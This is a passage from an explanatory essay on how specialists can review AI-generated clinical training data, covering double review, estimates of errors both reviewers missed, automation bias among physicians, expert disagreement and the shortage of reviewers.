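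*How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, recommends that two people assess every example independently. Reviewers first practise on examples that already have scores. The team then measures how well the reviewers agree and rewrites the instructions if agreement is poor. The tutorial also describes a data set in which GPT-4 expanded 167 expert-curated examples into more than 52,000, or about 311 for each original. Even at the fastest speed Shen and colleagues recorded, two reviewers would need about 3,200 hours in total to read them all. Nazar and colleagues say that nobody knows the best ratio of generated examples to originals.

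Double review is practical for smaller collections. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of medical error detection with 2,506 items in English, Chinese and Arabic. Language models turned exam questions into clinical notes, language researchers checked the notes, and two clinicians then reviewed every item. The clinicians still found problems in about 12% of the Arabic items, including outdated procedures. In the English test set, 7.5% of items had the wrong label, mostly because of confusion between the similar categories "management" and "treatment".

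For the Chinese items, one clinician reported problems in 5% and the other in 6.5%. Similar rates don't show that the two agreed, because they could have flagged different items. The overlap matters because it allows an estimate of what both missed:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

The two clinicians flagged 50 and 65 of every 1,000 items as flawed. If 40 items were flagged by both, the estimated total of flawed items is 81, and the clinicians together missed about six. If only 20 were flagged by both, the estimate rises to about 163, of which they missed 68. Shared misconceptions make this estimate too low, because they lead both reviewers to catch the same errors and miss the same ones.

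### Relying too much on the draft

A reviewer who sees a model's answer first may stop looking for a better one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. The 76.1% includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

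Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a model when its output is hard to check, so the problem may be worse for rare diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a model often kept their original diagnosis or changed it to a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help, though the estimates are very imprecise.

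The errors that reviewers miss may also be the subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to count errors in draft replies to patients. The drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors instead of 0.69, but a larger share of those errors were failures of clinical reasoning, such as not considering other diagnoses.

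One precaution is to have the specialist read the case and write down a diagnosis before seeing the one on file. This gives the hospital a chance of catching its mislabelled patient, who looks like someone with a common illness. It works only if the record contains enough information, and the short Spanish notes on suicidal behaviour perhaps did not. A second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict either. In a small analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician and in 3% when it answered first.

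In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling a model how to revise its draft took less effort than editing the draft by hand, but it introduced errors, so a record revised by a model needs another check. Editing by hand can amount to rewriting, as it did for the physicians in He and colleagues' study.

### When specialists disagree

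Even experts may disagree on the right label for a rare condition. *Diagnostic Differences in Expert Second-Opinion Consultation Cases at a Tertiary Sarcoma Center* reports that the second opinion differed from the original diagnosis in 38% of 581 cases sent to a centre for sarcomas, a group of rare cancers. At that rate, specialists would dispute about 15 of the hospital's 40 seeds. *Discrepancies in Lymphoma Diagnosis Over the Years* reports that the two diagnoses agreed in only 54.4% of cases at a Turkish centre for lymphoma, and attributes the disagreement partly to inadequate tissue staining at the original hospitals.

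These figures overstate disagreement on ordinary cases, because doctors tend to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure. *The cost-saving effect of centralized histological reviews*, a French study of sarcomas and similar tumours, found that the odds of disagreement were about ten times higher when a pathologist had requested a second opinion than in reviews within the expert network. Still, a disputed record is a poor seed for 248 variants. The hospital could ask a third specialist or keep the record without generating variants from it. Deleting every disputed record could remove the unusual forms of the disease from the training data.

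Reviewers also disagree about which errors matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted what they intended to be clinically significant errors in radiology reports, but the radiologists who read the reports judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. They may have been right about each report on its own, but a harmless false finding becomes a false sign of the disease if it appears in hundreds of training records. Reviewers of training data therefore need a separate written standard for which errors matter.

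The choice of standard can greatly change how many errors a review finds. *One note in three* (2026) used AI reviewers to check AI-written notes and found errors in 28% to 97% of them, depending on how strict the review was. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that all 98 clinician-written notes in their sample differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. Many of those notes might have passed under a different standard. The team also wrote a scale for grading the severity of errors. When two clinicians applied it to different sets of findings, 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones exactly, and the rest were one grade off.

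### Too few specialists

The main objection to requiring expert approval of generated data is that specialists are scarcest where developers most want to multiply examples. A disease with 40 known patients may have two or three doctors who know it well, and reviewing generated records takes them away from real patients.

Developers can save some of that time by using models to choose what the specialists read. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a language model flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and 117 of those contained true errors. Specialists who read only the flagged reports would review about a quarter of the total but miss any errors in the other 593.

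*CARE* tested a similar tool in 75 reviews by three clinicians. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the important omissions in the AI-written summaries. With automatic flags, reviews took about the same time and coverage rose to 79.0%, but this includes omissions that were flagged and that the clinician ignored. The share that the clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance.

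Another option is to send specialists only the records on which two models disagree. Suppose each model misjudges 8% of the 9,920 records, and their errors are as correlated as those of the strong judges tested by Hossain and colleagues. The specialists would read about 640 records, but they would not see another 470 that both models misjudge. They therefore need a random sample of the records on which the models agree. They should look especially for missing details, because Fox and colleagues found that most language-model judges barely beat chance at detecting omissions, whereas physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

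Hospitals can also share specialists. A national panel could check one set of seeds for every developer, much as the French network reviews tumours for many hospitals. Central review saved money in patient care, according to the French study, but a panel for training data might not pay for itself. Sharing real records raises privacy problems, specialists who trained together may share misconceptions, and any mistake the panel made would reach every developer who used its seeds.

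The remaining option is to amplify less or not at all. If the hospital has 40 hours of specialist time and wants two people to read every generated record, it can check about 370 records at the slower proofreading speed, or nine per seed. If reviewers need 11.4 minutes for each record, it can check only about 105, or fewer than three per seed. Neither number is nearly enough to balance the classes. The hospital could instead keep its 40 checked records, lower the threshold for raising an alarm, and send flagged patients to a specialist. That also takes specialists' time, but they would spend it on real patients, for whom they can order a genetic test.
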